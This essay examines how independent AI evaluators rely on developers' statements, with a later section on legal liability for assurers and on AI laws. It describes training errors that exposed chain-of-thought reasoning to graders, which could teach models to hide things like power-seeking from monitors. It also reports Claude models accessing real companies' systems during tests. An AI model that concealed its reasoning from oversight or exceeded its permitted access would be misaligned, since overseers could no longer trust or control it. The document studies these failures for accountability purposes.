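METR could not check some of Anthropic's answers. For example, it asked how Anthropic had calculated the increase in *effective compute*, an estimate of how much computing power a model's performance would have required if the algorithms had stayed the same. The figure helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4. Anthropic explained its method and later gave further details, including whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test fitted the trend from early in its training, but METR still couldn't directly verify the estimate. Anthropic also redacted the estimate from the public report, which METR agreed was appropriate, so the public has to trust Anthropic on a number it can't see.

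METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not stand up to a developer who tried to game the review. The 2025 review shows that a cooperative developer can give a wrong answer and will correct it if asked a precise enough question.

### The same problem in 2026

The later incidents involved *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model makes a very large number of attempts at tasks, called episodes, and receives a score, or reward, for each one. The score comes from a program or from another AI model acting as the grader. If the developer wants honest reasoning, the grader should see what the model did but not its chain of thought. When a software error also passes the reasoning to the grader, the grader may give a lower score to an attempt in which the model wrote "I'll cheat here". Over many episodes, the model can learn to leave such remarks out.

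Anthropic reported an error of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document it publishes about a new model's abilities and behaviour. The error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic later disclosed a separate error in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, where the chain of thought had been exposed to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. This error had gone unnoticed for a long time and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

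Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for letting the same kind of error happen repeatedly. It argued that after the small error, Anthropic should have changed its procedures so that the reasoning could not be exposed again. It estimated that noticing the larger problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of weeks' work. For example, Anthropic could have read 100 random inputs to the scoring system, or taken finished episodes, altered only the reasoning, and checked whether the scores changed. Redwood admits it is guessing about what went wrong inside the company, but it suspects that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

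Redwood also conceded that Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk didn't rely much on the chain of thought, so keeping the reasoning honest was not a top priority for the company. Redwood therefore didn't treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and thought the company tried harder on the parts its safety plan depended on.

This is fair to Anthropic, but it should worry anyone who relies on a developer's answers. A developer has the most reason to check the facts its argument depends on. An outside evaluator who reads the model's reasoning for signs of deception may need different facts, which the developer may have had whoever was free check. An evaluator should therefore tell the developer which answers its conclusion depends on, and ask how the developer established each one.

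### What METR knew when it reviewed Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR finished the second of its two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* contains much of what Anthropic told METR in private. METR asked the company more than two dozen questions. It learned, for instance, that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that a test of the model's ability to do harmful side tasks unnoticed had flaws in its method.

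The review doesn't mention any exposure of the chain of thought to the reward, either in METR's assessment or in the list of criticisms it removed after Anthropic's revisions. METR used the system card as evidence, so it probably had access to the disclosure of the small error. There is no sign that Anthropic told METR about the larger error, most likely because Anthropic hadn't found it yet. METR's description of the review also doesn't mention an assurance checklist or blind interviews. If METR had asked the checklist question about reasoning again, Anthropic could have answered in good faith and been wrong.

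The omission probably doesn't overturn METR's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was already uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals from the company's tests. It also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't depend on how Anthropic trained the model. But the omission weakens some smaller points. METR had withdrawn one minor criticism after Anthropic told it that the model generally reasoned openly about cheating in a certain test. That openness is less reassuring if training may have discouraged open reasoning elsewhere.

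When METR learned of flaws in Anthropic's test of harmful side tasks, it became slightly less worried about the result, because the flaws had probably made the model look more capable than it was. But it also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

On the page introducing the two reviews, METR promised a further update if the public version of Anthropic's report changed in a way that affected its opinion. It didn't promise to update for new facts about the model, and it doesn't appear to have revised the review since the larger error came out. Anyone who still relies on the March review has to account for that error themselves.

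### Accidental grading at OpenAI

Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. Soon afterwards, in about May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same sort of mistake. During part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, graders could read the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this by building an automated system to detect such cases and running it over past training.

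OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the model's reasoning had scored 1.5% of the episodes. OpenAI argued that this had probably done little harm, because graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't, and a measure of how easily a monitor could understand the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the measure was unaffected.

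Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It also described a scenario the evidence couldn't rule out. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it only in those. The model could learn never to mention the wish, while the average scores and the monitoring measure barely moved. Redwood thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had made the models suppress something of this kind. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario improbable but couldn't share their reasons.

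Redwood names only two affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Neither is on METR's list of its evaluations, where the OpenAI models since the summer of 2025 are GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether METR assessed any affected model, because the list is incomplete. It omits METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, for example. METR also examined OpenAI's most capable internal models for its pilot study of February and March 2026, but its published summary doesn't name them. Someone relying on the November 2025 report about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could ask OpenAI whether its scan covered that model, and what it found. The answer would be much better evidence than the original assertion that there had been no direct training pressure.

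In June 2026, about a month after the disclosure, METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol listed OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought as a reassuring sign. The summary doesn't mention the accidental grading. METR may well have had good reason to think that this model's chain of thought hadn't been graded, since OpenAI had by then built its detection system and given METR updated answers to a questionnaire. But a reader can't tell whether METR was relying on the results of a scan or on a statement of policy. Redwood adds that developers sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, so a habit of leaving things out could pass to a model whose own reasoning was never graded.

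### How evaluators state their reliance

Redwood Research was unusually clear about how far its assessment depended on trust. It described three ways to treat the gaps in OpenAI's evidence. A reader who assumes the missing facts support OpenAI will find the argument very reasonable. One who ignores every claim that OpenAI didn't back up will find it somewhat weaker. One who assumes OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade will find it "absolutely not convincing". Redwood's own assessment was closest to the second approach.

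The exercise takes a few minutes and works on any assurance. Its result depends on what the reader needs the assurance for. A customer choosing a chatbot can reasonably give OpenAI some benefit of the doubt, while a government checking whether OpenAI has kept an agreement probably has to assume the worst. Redwood's criticism improved the evidence, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. But OpenAI kept secret how much reinforcement learning the models had received in total, which it regards as commercially sensitive. That figure affects how much harm a slight bias in the grader could do.

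Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also test Anthropic's models. During the 2025 review, METR got permission to discuss with Apollo what it had seen in an early version of Opus 4. Neither Apollo nor the Institute seems to have published anything like METR's checklist, or a list of the developers' statements it relies on. That doesn't mean they rely on fewer statements, since they face the same limits on what outside testing can reveal. METR looks more dependent on developers partly because it has been more open about its dependence.

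### How the mistakes came to light

The known errors have something in common:

| What was wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Anthropic called the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning negligible | METR asked for details and Anthropic investigated |
| A small share of Opus 4.6's reasoning reached the reward | Anthropic noticed the error and reported it |
| About 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes had the same fault | Anthropic reported it, after missing it in two earlier models |
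| OpenAI's graders could read some models' reasoning | OpenAI built a detector and scanned past training |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" | METR reviewed the survey results |
| Anthropic overlooked a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | Anthropic found it while collecting records for METR |

METR reported the survey error in its review of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on whether AI could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it.

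The last case is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During security tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation but were connected to the internet, and they gained access to real companies' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three such incidents. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, it realised that the search had missed a set of them, and it found a fourth incident there, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The January incident happened before METR reviewed Opus 4.6, but it had not yet been discovered, so nobody could have told METR about it in March. Anthropic found it because it had to prepare its records for METR, not because METR asked a clever question.

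All of these look like honest mistakes. Both companies disclosed embarrassing facts that outsiders would probably never have discovered, and nothing suggests that anyone lied to an evaluator. No evaluator discovered any of the training errors by testing a model from outside. Outside observation seems to offer a hint at most. Redwood's post includes a guess that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but it attributes this mainly to other features of Anthropic's training, not to the errors. An outsider might notice such a difference without being able to tell what caused it.

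The list can't show that developers never lie, though, because a developer that hid a training run and kept its records consistent wouldn't appear on it. Follow-up questions and internal scans work when the people answering want to know the truth. That has been the case for METR and Redwood so far, or at least they haven't been able to detect any exceptions.

A developer's follow-up questions can also push answers in the wrong direction. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, mainly because none of 16 staff members surveyed thought it could be made to do so within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally disagreed. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that the company had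 followed up only with people who gave the inconvenient answer, and that this had pressured them to change their minds. Evaluators who ask for more detail should also ask about answers that support the developer's claim.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. This is right about most claims that a model is safe, but statements about training can be an exception if they are specific. An engineer can check the claim that "the grader saw the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes", whereas a claim that the pressure was "negligible" is nearly impossible to refute, because nobody has said how much pressure would be more than negligible. When a developer answers with an adjective like this, the evaluator should ask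 for a number.

### More access, and more redaction

For its pilot study in early 2026, METR assessed four companies rather than individual models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR said this process was not designed to provide robust accountability. Companies could withdraw without public notice at any time before they approved the use of their information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies,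 though many readers would have wanted them.

METR also came to depend more on developers because its tests were becoming too easy for the newest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with steady progress, and "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic supported this reading. The summary doesn't describe that evidence.

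That October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to close the gap between what it knows about its models and what evaluators know. An evaluator with such access might look up an answer about training instead of asking the company for it.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report 16 days apart, and its evaluators worked under different terms for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the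 evaluators had extensive private data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also has a section on chains of thought exposed to grading, a year after METR first asked about the problem.

The deeper access produced less public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing the redactions is much better than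 leaving readers unaware of them, but readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also left out the conclusion's qualifications, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was *likely* improving its models about twice as fast on *well-specified* tasks.

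Brinsa also describes METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but no test of a model would have revealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. Someone who has only the public version of a developer's report should ask whether the assurer read the private one, and whether the developer expressed the same confidence in both.

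## Who is liable in law and finance when the description was false

Most known errors in AI developers' answers came to light because someone inside the company checked again. People tend to check sooner when a wrong answer would cost them money. A relying party therefore has reason to ask who would be *liable*, meaning who would have to pay, if the source's description were false, both because it might get compensation and because the threat of paying gives the source and the assurer a reason to be careful beforehand.

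Only the threat of liability makes the description more likely to be true, and its effect is easy to overrate. Suppose a developer would owe $10 million if its statement about training were false, and there is a one in five chance that anyone would find out. A lie then costs $2 million on average, which is cheap if telling the truth would delay a release worth $50 million. Liability works better against honest mistakes, because a company that might owe $10 million has good reason to spend a few thousand dollars having an engineer read the training logs.

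### What the source may have to pay

A source that lies to get somebody's money commits fraud. The victim generally has to prove that the source knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, that the victim reasonably relied on it, and that this caused the loss. An outsider will struggle to prove what the source knew, and an honest mistake isn't fraud.

A *warranty* avoids much of this difficulty. It is a contractual promise that a fact is true, and whoever gives it owes damages if the fact is false, even if they sincerely believed it. The warranty shifts the loss to them but does not prove that the fact is true.

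CBS agreed to buy a group of magazines from the publisher Ziff-Davis, which warranted that the magazines' financial statements were accurate. CBS's accountants came to doubt the figures before the sale closed, but CBS completed the purchase, with both sides reserving their rights, and then sued. New York's highest court held in 1990 that CBS could claim despite its doubts, because it had paid for the seller's promise about the figures. A holder therefore shouldn't assume that anyone believed what a developer warranted. The negotiations may be better evidence of what the parties believed. If the developer offers to warrant that it "never" trained on the model's reasoning and its lawyers change this to "not to its knowledge", the holder should ask what the lawyers were worried about.

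Mortgage securities used warranties on a huge scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. Investors couldn't inspect every loan, so the seller warranted facts about each one, such as that the borrower lived in the house. If a warranty was false in a way that materially harmed the investors, the seller typically had to fix the problem or buy the loan back. This was sensible in principle, since the seller had the loan files and would pay for errors it missed by not reading them.

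The promise to buy back bad loans worked much less well when many loans failed at once, because sellers ran out of money. New Century, one of the largest lenders to risky borrowers, went bankrupt in April 2007 while banks were demanding that it buy back loans. Investors could also miss the deadline for suing. New York's highest court ruled in 2015 that the six-year limit ran from the date of the warranties, not from the date the seller refused to buy a loan back, so investors who found the false statements in the seventh year were too late.

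Sellers can also keep some of the risk. Schwarcz (2005), in *The Limits of Lawyering*, notes that companies selling bundles of loans or unpaid bills take the first share of any losses, to make up for buyers knowing less about the assets. This protects buyers better than a promise does, because the seller loses money first and nobody has to prove that it said anything false.

A customer that gets an AI developer to warrant its training history should check whether the rest of the contract limits the developer's liability. Software suppliers often cap what they will pay, sometimes at a year's fees. The customer would also need access to the training logs to prove a breach, and should ask for it before signing.

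### Who may sue the assurer

When the source can't pay, its victims often seek compensation from the assurer instead. PIP had already collapsed when the French courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

An assurer's client can sue under their contract. Outsiders have no contract with the assurer, so they usually claim *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning that the assurer carelessly told them something false and they lost money by relying on it. They must first show that the assurer owed them a duty of care, and courts disagree about which outsiders are owed one.

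The best-known American case is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was really insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate and lent the importer money. When it couldn't recover the money, it sued the accountants, and a jury awarded it $187,576, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In the New York Court of Appeals, Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim, warning that one slip could otherwise bring "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

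The accountants still had to face the claim of fraud. Raney (1968), in *Drafting and Use of Opinion Letters of Counsel*, explains that whether they committed fraud or made an "honest blunder" depends on how careless they were. Someone who certifies a balance sheet with no real idea whether it is right may be committing fraud even if they sincerely believe it. New York courts later allowed negligence claims too, but only from outsiders whose relationship with the assurer is nearly as close as that between parties to a contract.

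In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. An advertising agency had asked, through its own bank, whether a client was creditworthy. The client's bank replied favourably but "without responsibility", and the agency lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The court rejected the agency's claim because of that disclaimer.

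The House of Lords limited this duty in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo owned shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and bought the rest after seeing audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The claim failed because the auditors had reported so that shareholders could supervise management, not so that anyone could decide whether to buy shares. An assurer normally owes a duty only if it knows that its statement will reach a particular person or group, for a particular transaction, and that they will probably rely on it without checking.

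Most American states follow some version of section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and scholars. It limits liability to people whom the assurer means to guide, or knows the client means to guide, in a particular transaction or one much like it. The assurer needn't know their names. Some courts read this rule narrowly. According to FindLaw, Massachusetts limits claims against an auditor to people the auditor actually knows will receive and rely on the report.

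The differences are easier to see in a case where an auditor carelessly approves a company's accounts and three parties lose money by relying on them.

| Rule | A bank to which the auditor addressed the report | A bank the auditor couldn't name, though it knew the company would show the report to a lender | An investor who found the report online |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Can sue | Probably can't | Can't |
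| Section 552 | Can sue | Usually can, if the auditor knew about the loan | Can't |
| England | Can sue, unless a valid disclaimer prevents it | Possibly can | Can't |

Most readers of a published AI evaluation are in the position of the investor. If a careless evaluator costs them money, they probably can't recover any of it under these rules. They may still benefit from someone else's right to sue, for instance if the evaluator addressed its report to a large customer that would sue. Courts are generally more willing to hear claims about physical injury than about lost money, so someone who was injured might still be able to sue a careless evaluator.

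### When the assurer admits that it relied on the source

Even when someone has a right to sue, the assurer may have written "we have not verified these facts" in the document. Two American decisions support different answers on how much this protects the assurer.

In 2008, Marc Dreier, a New York lawyer, arranged a $50 million loan from Fortress Credit to companies controlled by his client, the property developer Sheldon Solow. Fortress asked for an independent legal opinion that the loan documents were valid and binding, and the law firm Dechert wrote one using papers that Dreier supplied. Dreier had arranged the loan without the companies' knowledge and forged their signatures. Powell (2017) reports that Dreier pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to twenty years in prison. Fortress tried to recover its money from Dechert.

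The New York Appellate Division rejected the claim in *Fortress Credit Corp. v. Dechert LLP* in 2011. Dechert had addressed the letter to Fortress and knew that Fortress would rely on it, so the relationship was close enough for a negligence claim. But Dechert had stated that it assumed the signatures were genuine and hadn't investigated the facts, and nobody had asked it to find out whether the deal was real. It also had no reason to suspect Dreier, who was Solow's lawyer and was guaranteeing the loan himself. Fortress had lent $60 million through Dreier two years earlier without suspecting anything, and its own lawyers had reviewed Dechert's letter.

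The relationship in *Kline v. First Western* was much less innocent, if the investors' allegations were true. First Western sold contracts for trading mortgage-backed securities, and the law firm Arvey, Hodes, Costello & Burman wrote three letters concluding that investors should be able to deduct certain losses from their taxes. Arvey stated that First Western had supplied the facts, that its opinion depended on investors having a reasonable expectation of profit, and that only First Western should rely on the letters. Two investors read the letters and bought contracts in December 1980. They lost money, and the tax authorities refused the deductions.

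The investors alleged that First Western's computer set the prices so that there was no real market risk, and that Arvey knew or had good reason to know this. Arvey had helped set up First Western, served as its general counsel, and represented an earlier, similar business through a tax investigation. By May 1979 it knew that its letters were reaching potential investors, about ten of whom contacted it.

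In *Kline v. First Western Government Securities, Inc.* (1994), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the disclaimers in Arvey's opinion letters didn't entitle it to avoid a trial. A lawyer who says that an opinion rests on the client's facts implies that they don't know those facts to be wrong. If the lawyer has good reason to know otherwise, the disclaimer is itself misleading. One judge dissented, arguing that nobody could reasonably rely on letters with such explicit warnings. The majority agreed that relying on the tax conclusions alone would have been unreasonable, but it wasn't prepared to say the same about Arvey's description of how the trading worked.

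Fortress sued under state law and its claim ended before any evidence was heard, whereas the investors in *Kline* used federal securities law and won only the right to a trial. What each firm had reason to know matters more to a reader than these legal differences. A stated assumption protects an assurer much better if the assurer has no grounds to doubt it. A holder who finds "we assumed the developer's statements were true" in an assurance should therefore ask how closely the assurer has worked with the developer. A close relationship gives the assurer better information, but it also makes the assumption harder to excuse if it is false.

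### When asking management is not enough

American law is stricter about shares and bonds sold to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which the pension funds used against Omnicare, a company has almost no defence if its registration statement is materially false. Its directors, its auditors and the underwriters (the banks that organise the sale) are also liable unless they can prove due diligence.

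For most of the document, this means proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. For parts that someone else certified as an expert, such as audited accounts, they don't have to investigate and need only show that they had no reasonable ground to think those parts were false. The auditors are responsible for the accounts they certified. The burden of proof is on the people who had access to the company, so the investor doesn't have to prove that they were careless.

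According to Sommer (1973), then an SEC commissioner, a federal court first worked out what these rules required in *Escott v. BarChris* (1968). BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 and was bankrupt the next year. The underwriters' lawyers had asked its officers sensible questions but accepted the answers without checking them against the company's contracts and records. The judge held that underwriters must make a reasonable attempt to verify what management tells them, because otherwise their involvement would add nothing for investors.

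BarChris's auditors failed for a similar reason. Before the sale, one of their accountants had to check whether anything since the audit had made the accounts misleading. He spent about 20 hours asking questions and received answers that satisfied him but, in the judge's words, "did nothing to verify them".

The WorldCom case tested the easier standard for audited accounts. WorldCom, an American telephone company, had hidden billions of dollars of ordinary costs by treating them as investments, and it went bankrupt in 2002. The banks that had sold its bonds argued that they were entitled to trust accounts audited by Arthur Andersen. In 2004 a federal judge refused to end the case on that ground. WorldCom had reported much lower costs, relative to its revenue, than its closest competitors, and the judge held that a jury could find this was a red flag that the banks should have investigated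 despite the audit. The banks settled for about $6 billion in total.

AI evaluations have no equivalent of section 11, but the two cases are a good guide to what "we made inquiries" ought to mean. If nobody independent has checked a fact, the assurer should do more than ask the developer about it. If an expert has checked it, the assurer can rely on the expert until something looks odd, such as a model scoring far below what its reported training should have produced.

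### A top rating built on the bank's own figure

In Australia, investors lost money because a rating agency accepted a number that it could easily have calculated itself. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro created a complicated investment whose buyers in effect insured large companies' debts. The investment could take on risk of up to 15 times the money they put in. After losses, it could increase its risk again up to that limit, which ABN Amro itself likened to a casino gambler doubling up. If the value fell below 10% of the original, the investment ended and buyers lost almost everything.

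ABN Amro wanted Standard & Poor's (S&P) to give the investment the highest rating, AAA. To earn it, the investment had to fail in less than 0.728% of computer simulations, generally 100,000 of them. The result depended heavily on *volatility*, a measure of how sharply the cost of insuring the debts moved up and down. Higher volatility meant more failures.

S&P first proposed a volatility of 35%, which it had used for another product, but the investment couldn't earn a AAA rating at that level with ABN Amro's other assumptions. The bank then told S&P in writing, five times, that the actual average had been 15%, when it had been 28% or 29%. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia found that S&P believed the bank and never calculated the figure, though it could easily have done so and a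 competent agency would have. She also found that S&P could not rationally have given the AAA rating without that error.

S&P made other generous choices. It assumed that a measure of insurance costs would stay low for one year and then rise. When it assumed two low years, the investment failed the AAA test. S&P had no rational basis for preferring one year, except that the investment then passed.

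By October 2006, S&P had decided that its volatility figure should be 25%, and ABN Amro had calculated the true average as 29%. On 31 October, S&P nevertheless gave an AAA rating to a new version of the investment, the Rembrandt 2006-3 notes. It ran no simulations because the bank had described the notes as a copy of an earlier version. The notes would not have qualified for AAA at 25% volatility. One senior S&P analyst called the reasoning behind the ratings "analytical bs at its worst".

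Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which managed deposits for councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of these notes. It sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils, which bought them because of the AAA rating. Insurance costs rose during the financial crisis and stayed high. The notes ended in October 2008, and the councils got back less than 10% of their money.

Justice Jagot held S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS responsible. The table gives the losses before interest. The councils' total is the sum of what each council could recover, as set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)* (2013).

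| Loss | Amount | Shares of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 councils' losses | About A$15.9 million | A third each for S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS |
| LGFS's loss on notes it had kept | About A$16 million | Half each for S&P and ABN Amro |
| LGFS's settlement with an insurer for which it had bought an earlier version | A$3.175 million | A third each for S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS |

S&P and ABN Amro also claimed against each other, but both claims failed, so S&P couldn't pass its share of the liability on to the bank that had misled it.

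The appeal court upheld almost all of this in June 2014, in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council*, but made one change in the councils' favour. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* explains that for one of the councils' claims, each of the three became liable for the entire loss. If one wrongdoer can't pay, victims can then collect everything from the others.

Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports that the court held S&P owed a duty to everyone who invested in the notes, even though S&P hadn't known which councils would buy them. S&P knew that investors would rely on its rating, and the investors had no way to repeat its analysis. The court also rejected the argument that the councils had themselves been careless. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015)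 says the original judgment is believed to be the first against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

Courts in other countries may not follow the Australian ruling. In *Australian Court orders rating agency to pay damages for misleading investors*, the law firm CMS doubted that English courts would be as sympathetic, at least to sophisticated investors. Still, the public is like the councils in one important way, because it can't repeat an AI evaluator's work. An evaluator that accepts a developer's figure for computing power when it could have asked the cloud company is making the same mistake as S&P.

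### Whether liability makes assurances better

Liability can make assurers say less. In *Lucky of 195 Madison St. Roofing & Contr. Inc. v Creif 109* (2023), the New York Appellate Division, which had protected Dechert, let a fraud claim proceed against a lawyer who had also relied on forged documents. He had written that he had made the inquiries he considered necessary, but he hadn't stated the assumptions that protected Dechert. The court thought he might have known about the fraud. *A Case of Negligent Fraud* (Siporin, 2023) criticises the decision and advises other lawyers to include such exceptions in their letters.

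A 2004 Massachusetts court ruling, described by FindLaw, may also encourage lawyers not to list what they examined. The law firm Hale and Dorr had told a group of banks that it knew of no lawsuit likely to do its client serious harm, and had listed 27 items it had examined. The list helped persuade the judge that the firm had implied superior knowledge, so the banks' misrepresentation claim could go ahead.

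Assurers can also withdraw. In July 2010, Congress removed a rule that had shielded rating agencies from liability under section 11. The big agencies promptly refused to let issuers include their ratings in registration statements. The SEC required those ratings for many bonds backed by loans, so new public sales of these bonds stalled for a few days, until SEC staff waived the requirement. Investors kept using the ratings, and the agencies avoided the new liability.

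Judges have disagreed about whether the extra care is worth this cost. New Jersey's highest court decided in 1983 that auditors should be liable to everyone who could foreseeably rely on their reports, partly because this would make audits more thorough. The state's legislature later narrowed the rule. The California Supreme Court rejected New Jersey's argument in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). The judges doubted that wider liability would improve audits much and pointed out that the client, not the auditor, controls the information in the accounts. Lenders and investors who want more protection can check for themselves or pay for a report addressed to them.

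That last suggestion works for a bank, but not for the councils or a member of the public reading an AI evaluation. And if the assurer owes nothing to the people who rely on its work, the paying client has the most say in how much of that work gets done. S&P's staff knew the rating was bad and complained to one another about it, but S&P issued it anyway.

Some liability seems better than none, but it matters a great deal what the assurer is liable for. Making evaluators pay whenever a model turns out to be dangerous would probably drive them away, especially small nonprofits that earn nothing from the work. It is much more reasonable to hold them liable for claiming checks they didn't do, or for repeating statements they had reason to doubt. An honest evaluator can avoid the first by describing its work accurately. A caveat such as "we did not see the training logs" is useful because it informs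 the reader about the evaluation, unlike a blanket disclaimer such as "we accept no responsibility for the contents of this report."

This approach would still leave a gap. One phone call to Solow's office might have exposed Dreier's forgery before $50 million changed hands, but Dechert had no duty to make it. Fortress and its own lawyers could also have called. An assurer that is clearer about what it hasn't checked leaves more of the checking to the reader, and most readers of an AI evaluation have no one they could ask to confirm the developer's account.

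Heavy liability for the source could discourage developers from looking for their own errors, which is how OpenAI found its accidental grading, because each error they found might lead to a lawsuit. Damages should therefore be lower for a company that finds and reports its own mistake than for one that waits for someone else to discover it.

A holder can add a column to the premise table for who would have to pay them if each premise were false. For METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an ordinary reader would probably write "nobody" in every row, at least under the private law described here. A business customer with a warranty from OpenAI could write "OpenAI, up to the cap" beside the facts that the warranty covered.

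## What AI rules attach to false statements and outside assessment

A reader who can't sue may still benefit if a regulator can punish the developer, even though any fine goes to the state. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on what AI developers say about their models, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce a much older law that bans deceptive claims. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

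The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Statements covered | Made to whom | Maximum penalty | Is an honest mistake excused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it; for large developers, also about following their own safety framework | Not limited | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
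| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Apparently not limited | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | The European Commission, when it asks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, unless the developer was negligent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same | National authorities and official certifiers, when they ask | Generally 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | Not expressly, but it can reduce the fine |
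| FTC Act, section 5 | Deceptive claims that affect consumers' choices | Consumers | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | No |
| White House Accord | None specifically | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the rule most likely to cover a developer's private answer to an evaluator. Its ban on false statements, in section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, applies to statements about "catastrophic risk". That broadly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

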